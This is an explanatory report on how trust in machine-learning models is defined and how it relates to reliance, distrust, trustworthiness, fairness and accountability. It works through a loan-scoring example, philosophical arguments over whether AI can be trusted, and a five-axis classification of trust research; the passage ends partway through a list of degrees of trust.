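# Trust in Machine Learning: Its Definitions, Its Kinds, and Its Relation to Understandability, Fairness, Accountability and Responsibility

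## What trust means when the thing trusted is a machine-learning model

Trust in machine learning is an attitude people take toward a machine-learning model, or toward the companies, tests and rules behind it. They expect it to do something that matters to them, and they accept that they will be worse off if it does not. Engineers and psychologists studied trust in autopilots and factory controllers before they turned to machine learning, because too much trust and too little both did damage. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The problem is harder with machine-learning models, because often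 nobody, including their makers, can say why a model gave the output it gave.

### A model that scores loan applicants

A machine-learning model is a rule for turning information about a case into a prediction. A computer finds the rule by searching past examples for patterns; no programmer writes it. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2022) uses "algorithm" for the general search method and "model" for the trained result.

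A lender, for example, might want to predict which applicants will default (fail to repay). It gathers records of past loans that show each borrower's income, employment and credit history, and whether the borrower defaulted. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the known outcomes. The developers then test the finished model on records they held back from training, comparing its predictions with what happened. For each new applicant, the model produces a risk score, such as a 12% chance of default.

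To turn a score into a decision, the lender also needs a threshold. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in the textbook chapter *Classification* that the best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default loses it $4,000. If the chance of default is p, the lender expects to gain 1,000(1 − p) − 4,000p dollars, which is positive only when p is below 0.2. So it refuses anyone who scores above 20%. This calculation leaves out what an applicant who would have repaid loses by being refused.

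Good test results can be misleading. If 5 borrowers in 100 default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is 95% accurate but doesn't help the lender identify who will default. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also stress that patterns are specific to the population they came from. A model trained mostly on salaried employees may do badly on the self-employed, and this won't show in a single accuracy figure if the test records are mostly salaried too. The lender also doesn't know whether the people it turned away in the past would have repaid.

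Some models are simple enough to read, such as one with ten factors that each have a weight. Many others pass hundreds of factors through thousands or millions of numbers. The developers can print out every number and still be unable to say why one applicant scored 12% and her neighbour 23%, because no single number corresponds to a reason. They may not even know which facts about a person the model is using. For instance, deleting sex from the data often has little effect, because many other features are each slightly correlated with it, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show that a model can infer it from enough of them together.

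Four parties have a stake in this model. The lender built or bought it and monitors it. A loan officer sees the score and decides on the loan. An applicant is affected by the decision but may never see the score. A regulator oversees the lender. The officer is the model's *user*, the applicant is its *subject*, and the lender and the regulator are its *controllers*.

### Two definitions of trust

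*Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports that most researchers who define trust in AI at all use one of two older definitions. The first comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The party that trusts (the trustor) is willing to be vulnerable, whether or not it can monitor or control the other party (the trustee), because it expects the trustee to do something that matters to the trustor. The second definition, by Lee and See, was made for machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or an automated system.

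Two studies that both report on "trust" may have measured different things, because papers define it differently or not at all. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of research on human-robot interaction, counted ten articles that did not define trust, about as many that used their own definition, six that used Lee and See's and only two that explicitly adopted Mayer's. Use of Mayer's model also varies by field. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) found that eight of 24 papers on human-computer interaction built on it, against one of 13 in software engineering.

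Both definitions require two parties, something at stake, uncertainty about the outcome, and an expectation that things will go well. Taking each element away is the easiest way to see what it does.

- **No second party.** Mayer and colleagues describe a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain. The farmer takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. A lender takes a risk on next year's unemployment rate in the same way.
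- **Nothing at stake.** Volunteers who rate loan scores in a laboratory, with nothing to lose, are reporting what Kim and colleagues call confidence. An officer whose bonus depends on the loans is in a position to trust.
- **No uncertainty.** If the officer could check at once whether an applicant will repay, there would be nothing left to trust the model with.
- **No favourable expectation.** Being able to predict the other party is not enough. Mayer and colleagues mention the boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news: perfectly predictable, and for that very reason nobody takes the risk of telling him. A model that refuses every freelancer is predictable too.

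Definitions of trust differ over what kind of state it is. Lee and See describe a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. For example, an officer believes the score has been right in most of her past cases, feels she can depend on it, intends to follow it, and then follows it. Lee and See place trust at the second step, as an attitude, and class Mayer's "willingness" as an intention. They separate the two because workload or an officer's confidence in her own judgement can change what she intends without changing how far she trusts the model. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish being willing to take a risk from taking it, which narrows the disagreement. This report follows Lee and See in treating trust as an attitude.

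Neither definition fits the loan case perfectly, though both fit the officer better than the applicant. Mayer and colleagues had in mind a trustee whom the trustor sees as acting with volition, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a model or only rely on it. The definitions fit the applicant less well because she is vulnerable to the model whether she is willing or not, and because the lender uses the model for its own goals, which only partly match hers.

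### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthiness is the trustee's ability to do what the trustor trusts it to do. Some accounts also require suitable motives or obligations; Mayer and colleagues list ability, benevolence and integrity. Reliance is behaviour, in this case acting on the model's output. Researchers do not always distinguish trustworthiness and reliance from trust. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues say they use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, which causes problems only when a model is trusted without being trustworthy, or the reverse.

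Suppose the lender's model predicts well for salaried applicants and badly for self-employed ones, and three officers at the bank can see its scores. Ana handles self-employed applicants and thinks highly of the scores, but her branch is not allowed to use them until next month, so she decides by hand. Ben handles salaried applicants. He has never looked into how the model performs, has no opinion of it, and reads each file himself. Carla also handles self-employed applicants. She has repeatedly seen the scores be wrong, but she follows them because bank policy requires it.

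| Officer | Trusts the score? | Is it trustworthy for these applicants? | Relies on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | No | Yes |

The model is the same in all three rows, but the middle column changes because trustworthiness depends on the task. This is why Mayer and colleagues insist that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?". Only the salaried cases justify Ana's good opinion of the model, and her mistake is to apply it to the self-employed too.

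Cases like Ana's and Carla's also occur in practice. Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. The users said they trusted the app, but they checked its answers before accepting them, and some would not use it in imagined situations with more at stake, such as helping a vet to treat a sick bird. Twenty keen users of a free bird app are too narrow a sample to show how common this is, but their answers show that a person can sincerely trust a system and still choose not to rely on it. Mayer and colleagues' model predicts this, since it holds that people act on their trust only when it exceeds the risk they see in the situation. A loan officer might follow the score on a $2,000 loan and set it aside on a $200,000 one, even though her opinion of the score is the same in both cases.

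People can also rely on AI more than their stated trust would suggest. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychology, reports a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but shifted their judgements about equally in response to both. Inferring these people's trust from their reliance would have been a mistake, as would predicting their reliance from what they said.

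### Distrust

Ben and Carla both lack trust in the score, but Ben has no opinion of it, while Carla expects it to fail. Carla's attitude fits a definition of distrust by Alon Jacovi and colleagues, which Miller (2022) adopts in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* Under this definition, a person distrusts a machine when she does not accept being vulnerable to it because she believes it will fail at the task. Carla's bank exposes her to the score anyway, but she has not accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* likewise treats it as fairly settled that it is possible to neither trust nor distrust somebody, and that distrust is more than not relying on them. One may choose not to rely on a colleague simply because she is busy.

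Some experimental evidence also suggests that trust and distrust should be measured separately. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the questionnaire researchers use most often to measure trust in AI. The questionnaire's designers meant its 12 items to yield a single score, running from distrust to trust. In the study, 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated the systems. A single scale fitted their answers poorly, while two separate scales, one for trust and one for distrust, fitted acceptably. The result deserves some caution because the five distrust items are also the five negatively worded ones, and people may answer negative wording differently whatever the subject.

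If trust and distrust are separate, one person may be able to have both at once. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) agrees in principle that they can coexist, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that they cannot when they concern the same matter. The two views are probably compatible, because trust in one matter can coexist with distrust in another. An applicant can trust the lender to keep her bank statements private while distrusting its model's judgment of freelancers, and a questionnaire about "the system" as a whole would record some of each.

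"Distrust" has a second use that causes confusion. Lee and See apply the word whenever trust falls short of what the system can do. By that standard, an officer distrusts a score that is right nineteen times in twenty if she expects it to be right nine times in ten, even though she expects it to do well. In this report, distrust means expecting failure, which is not in itself a defect. Carla, for example, is right about the model, and the bank would lose less money if it listened to her.

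### Understandability, fairness, accountability and responsibility

Four other ideas come up wherever people discuss trust in models.

*Understandability* is how well a particular person can grasp how a model works or why it gave an output. A developer may understand the training procedure in detail while an applicant cannot find out why the model gave her a score of 23%.

*Fairness* means giving people or groups the treatment they are owed. Researchers measure it with several statistical criteria, which can conflict. One is whether the model wrongly flags creditworthy women as often as creditworthy men.

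*Accountability* is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. The lender, for example, is accountable to the regulator.

*Responsibility* for an outcome means having had the task, having caused the outcome, or being the one who may have to take the blame or pay for it. When the model wrongly refuses a good applicant, these may be three different parties: the officer whose job was to decide, the developer whose data left out the self-employed, and the lender that has to pay compensation.

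Understandability, fairness, accountability and responsibility might each bear on trust in at least four ways, though people often speak as if more of any of them meant more trust. One of them might be part of trust, as fairness would be if trusting the lender simply meant expecting fair treatment. It might be a cause of trust, as when an officer warms to a model because its scores now come with explanations, whether or not the explanations are accurate. It might be evidence, such as an audit of error rates that gives the regulator grounds to think the model trustworthy. Or it might be a substitute for trust. An applicant who can appeal to a person, and collect compensation if the refusal was wrong, has less to lose and so less need to trust anybody. Mayer and colleagues make the same point about workplaces, where an employee may cooperate with a colleague he does not trust because a powerful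 manager would punish any betrayal. If accountability works the same way, applicants could deal safely with a fully accountable lender without trusting it.

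## Whether a model can be trusted or only relied on

Most philosophers who write about trust hold that it is reliance plus something more. They would say that an applicant who deals with a lender only because a regulator would punish any mistreatment relies on the lender without trusting it. Several of them conclude that people can rely on a machine-learning model but cannot trust one.

These philosophers use "reliance" to mean more than acting on a model's output. In Richard Holton's account, people rely on something happening when they plan as if it will happen, even if they have doubts. People rely on seat belts and tides as well as on one another.

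The standard example of reliance without trust comes from Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could set their clocks by it. If he had slept in one day, they might have been late and annoyed, but he would not have let them down, since he was not walking for their sake. Baier writes that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

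On Baier's view, trusting includes relying, so Ana, the loan officer who admires the scores but is not yet allowed to use them, does not yet trust them. She does trust them by Lee and See's definition.

### What trust adds to reliance

Philosophers disagree about the extra element, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports objections to every answer it surveys.

Baier's answer is that to trust people is to rely on them to act out of goodwill towards you, and not from selfishness or indifferent habit. Holton objected that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill to get her money, but does not trust her. People also trust strangers to behave decently without supposing the strangers wish them well. Karen Jones tried to repair the account by adding that the truster expects the trusted person to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Jones later gave up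 on goodwill. It is too strict a requirement if it means friendly feeling, and it explains very little if it covers any decent motive.

Holton looked instead at the attitude of the person who trusts. In his account, people who trust someone take the "participant stance", which means they treat that person as responsible for their actions and are ready to feel betrayed by them. Katherine Hawley replied that this account still counts some cases of mere reliance as trust. Her partner might come to rely on her to cook every evening and treat her as a responsible person, although she never agreed to cook and would not want him to make it a matter of trust.

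Hawley concluded that the missing element was a commitment. To trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it, whatever their motive. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. Jason D'Cruz gives a counterexample from lending. A financier buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. He believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay and does not rely on them to do so, but it seems wrong to say that he distrusts them, since he has only placed a bet.

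C. Thi Nguyen drops the requirement that the trustee be a person. In his account, to trust something is to rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will fail, as a climber relies on a rope. People can therefore trust machines, but Kant's neighbours would also count as trusting him once they stopped checking his walk against another clock. Baier's example was meant to show that they only relied on him.

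| Extra element | Can the officer trust the score? | Can the applicant trust the lender? |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | No, a calculation bears her no goodwill | Only if its staff care about her interests as well as the bank's |
| Participant stance | No, she cannot sensibly hold a score responsible | Yes, if she holds the lender responsible and would feel betrayed |
| Commitment | Only if a machine's purpose can count as a commitment | Yes, if the lender has undertaken to assess her properly |
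| Unquestioning attitude | Yes, once she stops checking it | Yes, once she stops wondering how it will treat her |

The applicant's column is about the lender because she hardly relies on the score. She may not know it exists, so she can't plan around it.

### The argument that nobody can trust AI

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that AI itself is not something people can trust. Ryan criticises guidelines from a European Commission expert group that extended trust to AI systems as well as to the people and organisations behind them. He limits his argument to AI built for specific tasks, such as the lender's model.

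Ryan sorts accounts of trust into three kinds. On a *rational* account, trusting is predicting that the trustee will do something, and its motive does not matter. On an *affective* account, the trustor expects the trustee to act out of goodwill. On a *normative* account, she expects it to do what it ought to do, and may blame it if it does not. All three require confidence, a belief in the trustee's competence, and vulnerability, and people can have all of these towards AI. The affective and normative accounts also require a suitable motive and the possibility of betrayal. The argument then runs:

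1. Trust is rational, affective or normative.
2. Affective trust requires a trustee that can care about the trustor, and AI cannot care about anyone.
3. Normative trust requires a trustee that can bear responsibility for what it does, and AI cannot.
4. AI can satisfy the rational account, but that account describes only reliance.
5. So people can rely on AI but cannot trust it.

It is hard to dispute that a loan model cannot care, since it would give the same applicant the same 23% whoever was counting on it. It is less clear that trust requires care, because our trust in strangers is a problem for accounts that base trust on goodwill. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) quotes Simon Blackburn's remark that we often trust people "without knowing much about the psychology of the one-trusted".

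The claim about responsibility conflates what we expect a system to do with whom we blame when it fails. A smoke alarm ought to go off in a fire, but if it doesn't, people blame the manufacturer rather than the alarm. Philip Nickel bases his account of trust in medical AI on this distinction. In his account, a doctor directs her expectation about what ought to happen at the system, but she directs her blame at its designers. Ryan could reply that if the blame belongs to the designers, so does the trust. That reply is reasonable, but it needs an argument that trust and blame must always have the same object.

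The three-way classification also does not fit every account of trust. Nguyen's later account of trust as an unquestioning attitude belongs to none of the three kinds. Margaret Urban Walker's account, which Ryan groups with the normative theories, does not fit well either. Walker thinks people can be trustworthy from almost any motive, including fear of penalties, so long as they do what they should.

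Most of the weight falls on the claim that rational trust is only reliance. Ryan supports it with three considerations.

An employer might treat the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but it would be odd to call him trustworthy. The example works because he has a worse motive, which would show if the sanctions went away. A loan model has no such motive, so its lack of a good one is not a warning in the same way.

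Another argument comes from Onora O'Neill, who observed that competent people with the same evidence tend to agree about how reliable somebody is but often disagree about whether to trust them. This counts against treating trust as mere prediction, but people disagree in the same way about models. Two officers can accept that a score is right nineteen times in twenty, and one stops rereading the files while the other keeps rereading them, though neither has any view about the model's motives. O'Neill's observation therefore supports an account like Nguyen's as much as it supports Ryan's conclusion.

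The last consideration is betrayal. When a computer will not start or a lift is out of order, people feel disappointed but not betrayed. Ryan also cites Herman Tavani's story about a robot chauffeur that refuses to drive through a red light when Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to a hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to say the robot had betrayed him.

Kelp and Simion (2024) later reply to this line of argument in *Trustworthy AI*. They borrow Hawley's example of a man who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but they have no right to complain if he does not. On this reading, the difference between betrayal and disappointment is whether one was entitled to expect something or merely predicted it. People can be entitled to expect things of a machine, because there are facts about how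 it should work. Kelp and Simion add that believers trust a God who they think could never betray them. They also point out that if trust in machines is impossible, everybody who claims to trust their car is mistaken, and that mistake needs an explanation.

Examples are unlikely to settle whether a model can be trusted or only relied on. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) observe that philosophers disagree about both how to define trust and which relationships count as trust, so there is no agreed set of cases to test a definition on.

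Even if the argument succeeds, Ryan accepts that people can trust the organisations and individuals behind a system. Users of eBay, for instance, rely on its algorithms and trust the company. Similarly, the officer could rely on the score and trust the team that built it, and the applicant could trust or distrust the bank.

### Obligations that come from functions

Simion and Kelp accept that AI may well have neither goodwill nor character, and conclude that trustworthiness must be something else. Some self-driving cars are more trustworthy than others, and learning that none of them has a character would not change that. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. The stronger a person's or machine's disposition to meet a particular obligation, the more trustworthy it is in that respect. When we call something trustworthy without qualification, the conversation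 determines which obligations count and how strong the disposition must be.

A machine gets its obligations from its functions, as a heart does. A heart ought to pump blood and is malfunctioning if it does not. Pumping blood is its function because hearts that did so benefited our ancestors, which helps explain why hearts still exist. Simion and Kelp call a function with this kind of history *etiological*. Artefacts also have *design* functions, which come from their makers' intentions. A knife has both, since its maker intended it to cut and people went on making knives because they cut. Where the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority.

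Their main example is a cancer-detection system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works as its makers intended, yet it is plainly less trustworthy than a rival system that recognises them. If a machine's commitments came from its design, as one might suppose when extending Hawley's account to AI, this system would break none of them. But it does fail to do what keeps cancer-detection systems in existence.

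The lender's model could fail in the same way. Suppose its developers wanted it only to fit their records, which were mostly of salaried borrowers. It fits those records but predicts poorly for the self-employed. Lenders keep using credit models because they help predict who will repay, so this one fails to meet an obligation that its developers never gave it. The officer can therefore ask whether the model is trustworthy without imagining that it has good intentions.

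Simion and Kelp also think that credit-scoring systems probably have an obligation to be explainable, because people need to know why a lender refused them a mortgage. This obligation is harder to derive from their definition, because explaining refusals would have to be part of the reason credit models still exist. Lenders might equally have kept using a model that predicted defaults cheaply and explained nothing. If a law requires lenders to give reasons, the obligation belongs to the lender rather than the model.

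J. Adam Carter raised a dilemma about which functions create obligations. If only the function of representing something accurately does, as in tumour detection, then AlphaCode, a system that Google DeepMind built to write useful programs, could not be trustworthy however well it worked. If every function does, then YouTube's recommender system is fully trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, even when it does so by promoting conspiracy theories.

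Kelp and Simion answer that every function counts, so the recommender is indeed trustworthy *at keeping people watching*. In the same sense, a person can be a trustworthy gang member, partly because they carry out killings promptly. Moral norms govern whether and how we should use the recommender, but they don't affect how trustworthy it is.

This is consistent, but it makes the account much less useful to the applicant. Suppose credit models stay in use because they are profitable. A model could then be an entirely trustworthy credit model while rejecting people who would have repaid, because small loans to them earn too little. The bank could trust it to do that, but the applicant could not infer from its trustworthiness how it would treat her.

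Other critics tried to close this gap or questioned the foundations:

- **Rune Nyrup** would take a machine's obligations from the norms that *ought* to govern the social practice it takes part in. A model that served the bank at applicants' expense might then fail by the standards of good lending. Kelp and Simion object that factory machines also take over human roles in social practices, and it is implausible that moral norms apply to them.
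- **Fei Song** would have us trust the whole network, provided that the people in it have goodwill and the machines in it are reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that such a network can still treat a group unjustly, as in systemic racism. A bank with kind officers and an accurate model could do the same.
- **Dong-yong Choi** denies that having a function puts a machine under any obligation to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion answer that the obligation holds only when the machine is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs does nothing wrong. This clarifies what the obligation would be, but Choi was asking why there is one. It also leaves someone to decide whether self-employed applicants belong to the model's normal conditions.

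### Whether reliability is enough

Zanotti and colleagues instead ask what people want the phrase "trustworthy AI" for. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European expert group, had called its guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy. But the group's guidelines list seven requirements, and accuracy and resistance to attack come under just one of them. The word "reliable" does not cover the others, which include privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and human oversight.

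They therefore propose separate notions of trust for people and for AI, with a shared core. In both, the trustor is vulnerable and uncertain, and the trustee must be reliable, but reliability is not enough. Trust between people also involves the trustee's moral obligation. If Jessie holds a shaky ladder while a colleague climbs it, for example, Jessie is morally obliged not to let go on purpose. Trust in an AI system instead involves further features such as fairness, transparency and respect for users' autonomy.

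The proposal is partly a stipulation. A regulator who wants a loan model to be accurate, fair and open to inspection can ask for those properties without mentioning trust. The ladder example also differs from the model in an important way, because Jessie has the obligation herself, whereas people have to build fairness into a model and check that it is there. Still, the proposal gives the regulator a reason to object when a lender calls its model trustworthy based on test results alone.

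Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, would rather not call AI trustworthy. They define trusting someone morally as expecting them to do the right thing for the right reasons. AI cannot act for moral reasons, and they argue that its users would be no better off if it could.

Their example is a tool that scores reports of child mistreatment for a welfare service. An investigation is mandatory above a certain score, and below it a human screener decides whether to investigate. The screener needs to tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones. If a morally perfect person produced the scores instead, the screener could not tell from her good conscience whether her estimate was right. Learning that she had felt fear rather than sadness when she gave a family 15 out of 20 would not help much either.

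Dorsch and Deroy suggest that trust in someone's character is useful when there is no track record. You might let your partner cut your hair even though they have never cut anyone's, because you know they will be careful for your sake. A machine-learning system can have a track record if its developers train it on cases with known right answers. They can measure how reliable it is and tell the user, who can then decide how far to depend on it.

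This is mostly persuasive in the officer's case. Knowing that a score is often wrong about the self-employed helps her much more than thinking of it as well-meaning would. But lenders can check only some of the scores, since they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Dorsch and Deroy themselves define reliability as success in relevant cases that did not happen as well as in those that did, so a record of accepted borrowers cannot fully establish it. A self-employed applicant scored by a model trained on salaried ones is in a position similar to the haircut case, except that the model cannot take extra care to make up for its lack of relevant training data.

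Figures on reliability are even less useful to the applicant, because she has no say in how much weight the score gets. Even with a perfectly accurate score, the bank could offer her a loan on terms that exploit her. Whether it would do so depends on its motives and commitments, the subjects Baier and Hawley wrote about.

### Trust as a degree of reliance

All these positions treat trust as something more than reliance. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, instead takes reliance as basic and treats trust as a quantity that describes it. On this account, other things being equal, a person trusts a system more the less she monitors it and the more she expects to gain from relying on it. She expects to gain more when she is more confident that the system will succeed.

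Ferrario imagines a lung specialist, Bob, who uses AI to read X-rays. Bob accepts the correct readings and rejects the wrong ones, but only after studying the documentation, comparing it with new research and interrupting his colleagues for second opinions. His colleagues decide just as well with far less effort, so they rely on the system as appropriately as Bob does but trust it more. If the hospital made everyone do the same checks, Bob's trust could still grow as he became more confident.

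This gives researchers something to measure, such as the time a user spends checking, and avoids the question of goodwill. However, Ferrario accepts that any reliance involves some degree of trust. Carla, who follows the score only because she has to, would then trust it at least slightly, and Ana, who cannot use it yet, would not trust it at all. Under Lee and See's definition, by contrast, Ana would trust the score and Carla would not.

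### Which disagreements are only about words

Ryan would say that the officer cannot trust the score, and Simion and Kelp would say that she can. But both sides could accept that the model has no feelings, that punishing it would be pointless, and that it is more accurate for some applicants than for others. They need not disagree about anything the officer could observe, so their dispute is mostly about how to use the word "trust".

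The choice of definition still matters because people use the word "trust" to separate trust from mere reliance, to explain why people cooperate, to make sense of how they feel when someone lets them down, and to say what distrust is. A concept that applies only to persons and organisations is useful to the applicant because it explains why she would feel wronged, and not merely unlucky, if the bank promised to read her whole file and did not. It also explains how trust can improve behaviour, since a bank employee, unlike a model, may try harder when he learns that she is counting on him. A wider concept like Nguyen's is more useful to the officer because it identifies the moment when she stops checking the model, after which its mistakes may go unnoticed.

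The narrow concept of trust is weakest in its account of distrust. Zanotti and colleagues point out that if only persons can be trustworthy, calling an AI system untrustworthy is as much a mistake as calling it trustworthy. Carla could say only that she would rather not rely on the score, and she would need another word for expecting it to fail.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same terms. One is whether harm to applicants is a defect in the model or only in how the bank uses it. Kelp and Simion place it in the use, so an auditor who applied their account could pass a profitable model that treats applicants badly, while one who followed Zanotti and colleagues could not. Another is whether it is enough to tell users how reliable a system is. This seems far more likely to be enough for people who can disregard a score than for people who have to accept the decision.

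There is also a factual disagreement about how talk of trusting AI affects people. Ryan expects talk of trustworthy AI to mislead them about what the technology is and to shift responsibility away from the companies that make it. Kelp and Simion expect that people who cannot trust diagnostic AI will refuse to rely on it and so miss cancers it would have found. Both could be right, and experiments on how people respond to such talk would show more than further work on defining trust.

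## Who trusts what, on what basis and for what purpose

Two people can agree on a definition of trust and still mean different things by "trust in AI". A developer who wants loan officers to notice wrong scores and a bank that wants more customers to apply online may both say they are working on trust. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) separates such projects by classifying writing on the subject along five axes, each of which is a question with three possible answers.

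| Axis | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Who trusts? | The *user*, the *subject* or the *controller* |
| Object | What do they trust? | The *technology*, the *organisation* that makes or uses it, or *structures* such as laws, penalties and oversight bodies |
| Basis | On what basis? | *Cognitive* (understanding how the AI works or performs), *social* (dealings with the people behind it) or *affective* (feelings such as fear or being cared for) |
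| Objective | What is the goal? | To *gain*, *maintain* or *restore* trust |
| Impact | Why does trust matter? | *Epistemic* (people decide better when their trust matches the facts), *instrumental* (people adopt the technology or share their data) or *intrinsic* (trust is good in itself, for example as peace of mind) |

"Agent" here means the party that trusts, not an AI agent. If any answer can go with any other, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations. This count leaves out differences within each category. For example, developers, purchasers, auditors and regulators are all controllers, but they want different things.

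### Where the categories come from

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and universities, brought together 30 academics and industry professionals to compile a reading list on trust in AI. Participants suggested texts, and the group dropped any that at least two participants independently objected to. That left 78 texts, most of which were academic. They leaned towards explainability, so the group decided to add works on topics the list had missed, such as social-science accounts of trust.

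Knowles and colleagues, who belonged to the group, looked for differences in who trusted what and why. They turned these differences into categories, then reread the texts to check and extend the categories.

They next applied the categories to papers from the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading academic conference on those subjects. Of the papers it published between 2018 and 2021, 57 (24.3%) discussed trust in AI in enough detail to classify. None of these required a new category.

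This support is weaker than it sounds because the same researchers coded both sets of texts, and they already had the categories when they read the second. They also had to infer many codes, because authors seldom state whose trust they mean. Some texts on the original list did not mention trust. Another team might have divided the categories differently, so the best test of the classification is whether it helps separate cases that people confuse.

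### Three common patterns and the papers that depart from them

Some answers tend to occur together. Knowles and colleagues describe three patterns, each linked to a different way of promoting trust:

- **Better decisions through transparency.** A user needs to understand the technology and its limits well enough to decide what to do with its output. The officer, for example, should know that the score is less accurate for self-employed applicants.
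- **Wider uptake through fairness.** An organisation wants to gain the confidence of the people its AI affects, so that they will accept it. It therefore makes a visible effort to be fair.
- **Less harm through accountability.** Many people distrust AI in general. Rules and oversight that make AI trustworthy would allow them to feel safe.

The FAccT papers only partly follow these patterns. The transparency papers come closest, but more often aim to gain trust than to maintain it. Knowles and colleagues find this surprising because people usually want an explanation when a system they already use does something unexpected.

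Of the 23 fairness papers, 10 treat the technology as the object of trust. This makes sense when the trustor is a user or a controller, but much less when the trustor is a loan applicant, who cannot inspect the model. The applicant can instead trust the lender, or the law that constrains it. The fairness papers also tend to aim at gaining trust and to value trust for its usefulness, but individual papers seldom connect the two. They more often link gaining trust to better decisions.

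The accountability papers, the smallest group, depart furthest from the expected pattern. They contain little about regulators' trust or about structures. Where they discuss controllers, the object of trust is often an organisation and the basis social. Knowles and colleagues think it odd for a regulator to trust a company in this way. The regulator would be safer trusting the company's documented procedures than its own good relations with the managers.

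The patterns are simplifications, so a departure from one isn't necessarily a mistake. The pattern about uptake is also doubtful. Knowles and colleagues point out that a purchaser's distrust may well stop a sale, but users and subjects often cannot avoid a system they distrust. An applicant who needs a mortgage may have to accept automated scoring even if she distrusts it. The lender then has less commercial reason to earn her trust than the pattern suggests.

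The two sets of texts also differ over distrust. Texts on the original reading list commonly treat it as unwarranted and perhaps caused by poor communication of the technology's merits. Many of the FAccT papers treat it as the right attitude until developers and companies have dealt with the technology's harms.

### What people look for in a trustee

Trust that has a cognitive basis depends on understanding something about the trustee. Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that make a trustee seem trustworthy. *Ability* is skill in a particular area. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the trustor for reasons other than profit. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Few loan applicants would see integrity in a lender that always put profit first, because they would not find that principle acceptable.

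In *Measuring Trust Inside Organisations*, Dietz and Den Hartog (2006) add *predictability*, which means behaving consistently. They think trust may fail if any of the four seems to be missing, although people weigh them differently in different situations.

A trustee can have some of the four qualities and lack others. Suppose a lender predicts defaults skilfully and applies its published rules to everyone, year after year, but has no interest in its customers beyond the profit on their loans. It has ability, integrity and predictability but lacks benevolence. An applicant could reasonably trust it to assess her correctly, but not to warn her that she was borrowing too much.

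It is less clear how the four apply to a model. In *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019) apply all four to machine learning and look for technologies that could support each one. In *Trust in AI*, a review of 329 papers, Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) argue that honesty and benevolence matter less for AI because it has no intentions. They also argue that trust depends heavily on how capable users think the system is.

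Benevolence and integrity still matter if the trustee is the company. Siau and Wang observe that people may trust a technology, its provider or both, and that trust in one affects trust in the other. This makes some questionnaires hard to interpret. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) includes the statement that an automated loan system "is not opportunistic". A model cannot be opportunistic in the way a person can, so people who agree with this may be thinking of the bank.

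Questionnaires about trust between people can have the opposite problem. Dietz and Den Hartog examined fourteen measures of trust at work and found that integrity was the most common theme, while two had no items on competence. A researcher who adapted one of those two for loan officers would miss competence, which is what the officers most need to judge about a score.

### Degrees of trust

Dietz and Den Hartog also describe five degrees of trust. They were writing about people within the same organisation and explicitly set aside trust between companies and customers, so applying the degrees to a borrower and a lender stretches their account:

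1. **Deterrence-based.** The borrower deals with the lender only because penalties would stop it from cheating her.
2. **Calculus-based.** She is still suspicious, but has worked out that the likely benefits exceed the costs.
3. **Knowledge-based.** She has borrowed from this lender before and is confident because she knows how it behaves.
4. **Relational-based.** Over the years, she and the manager of a small local lender have grown fond of each other.
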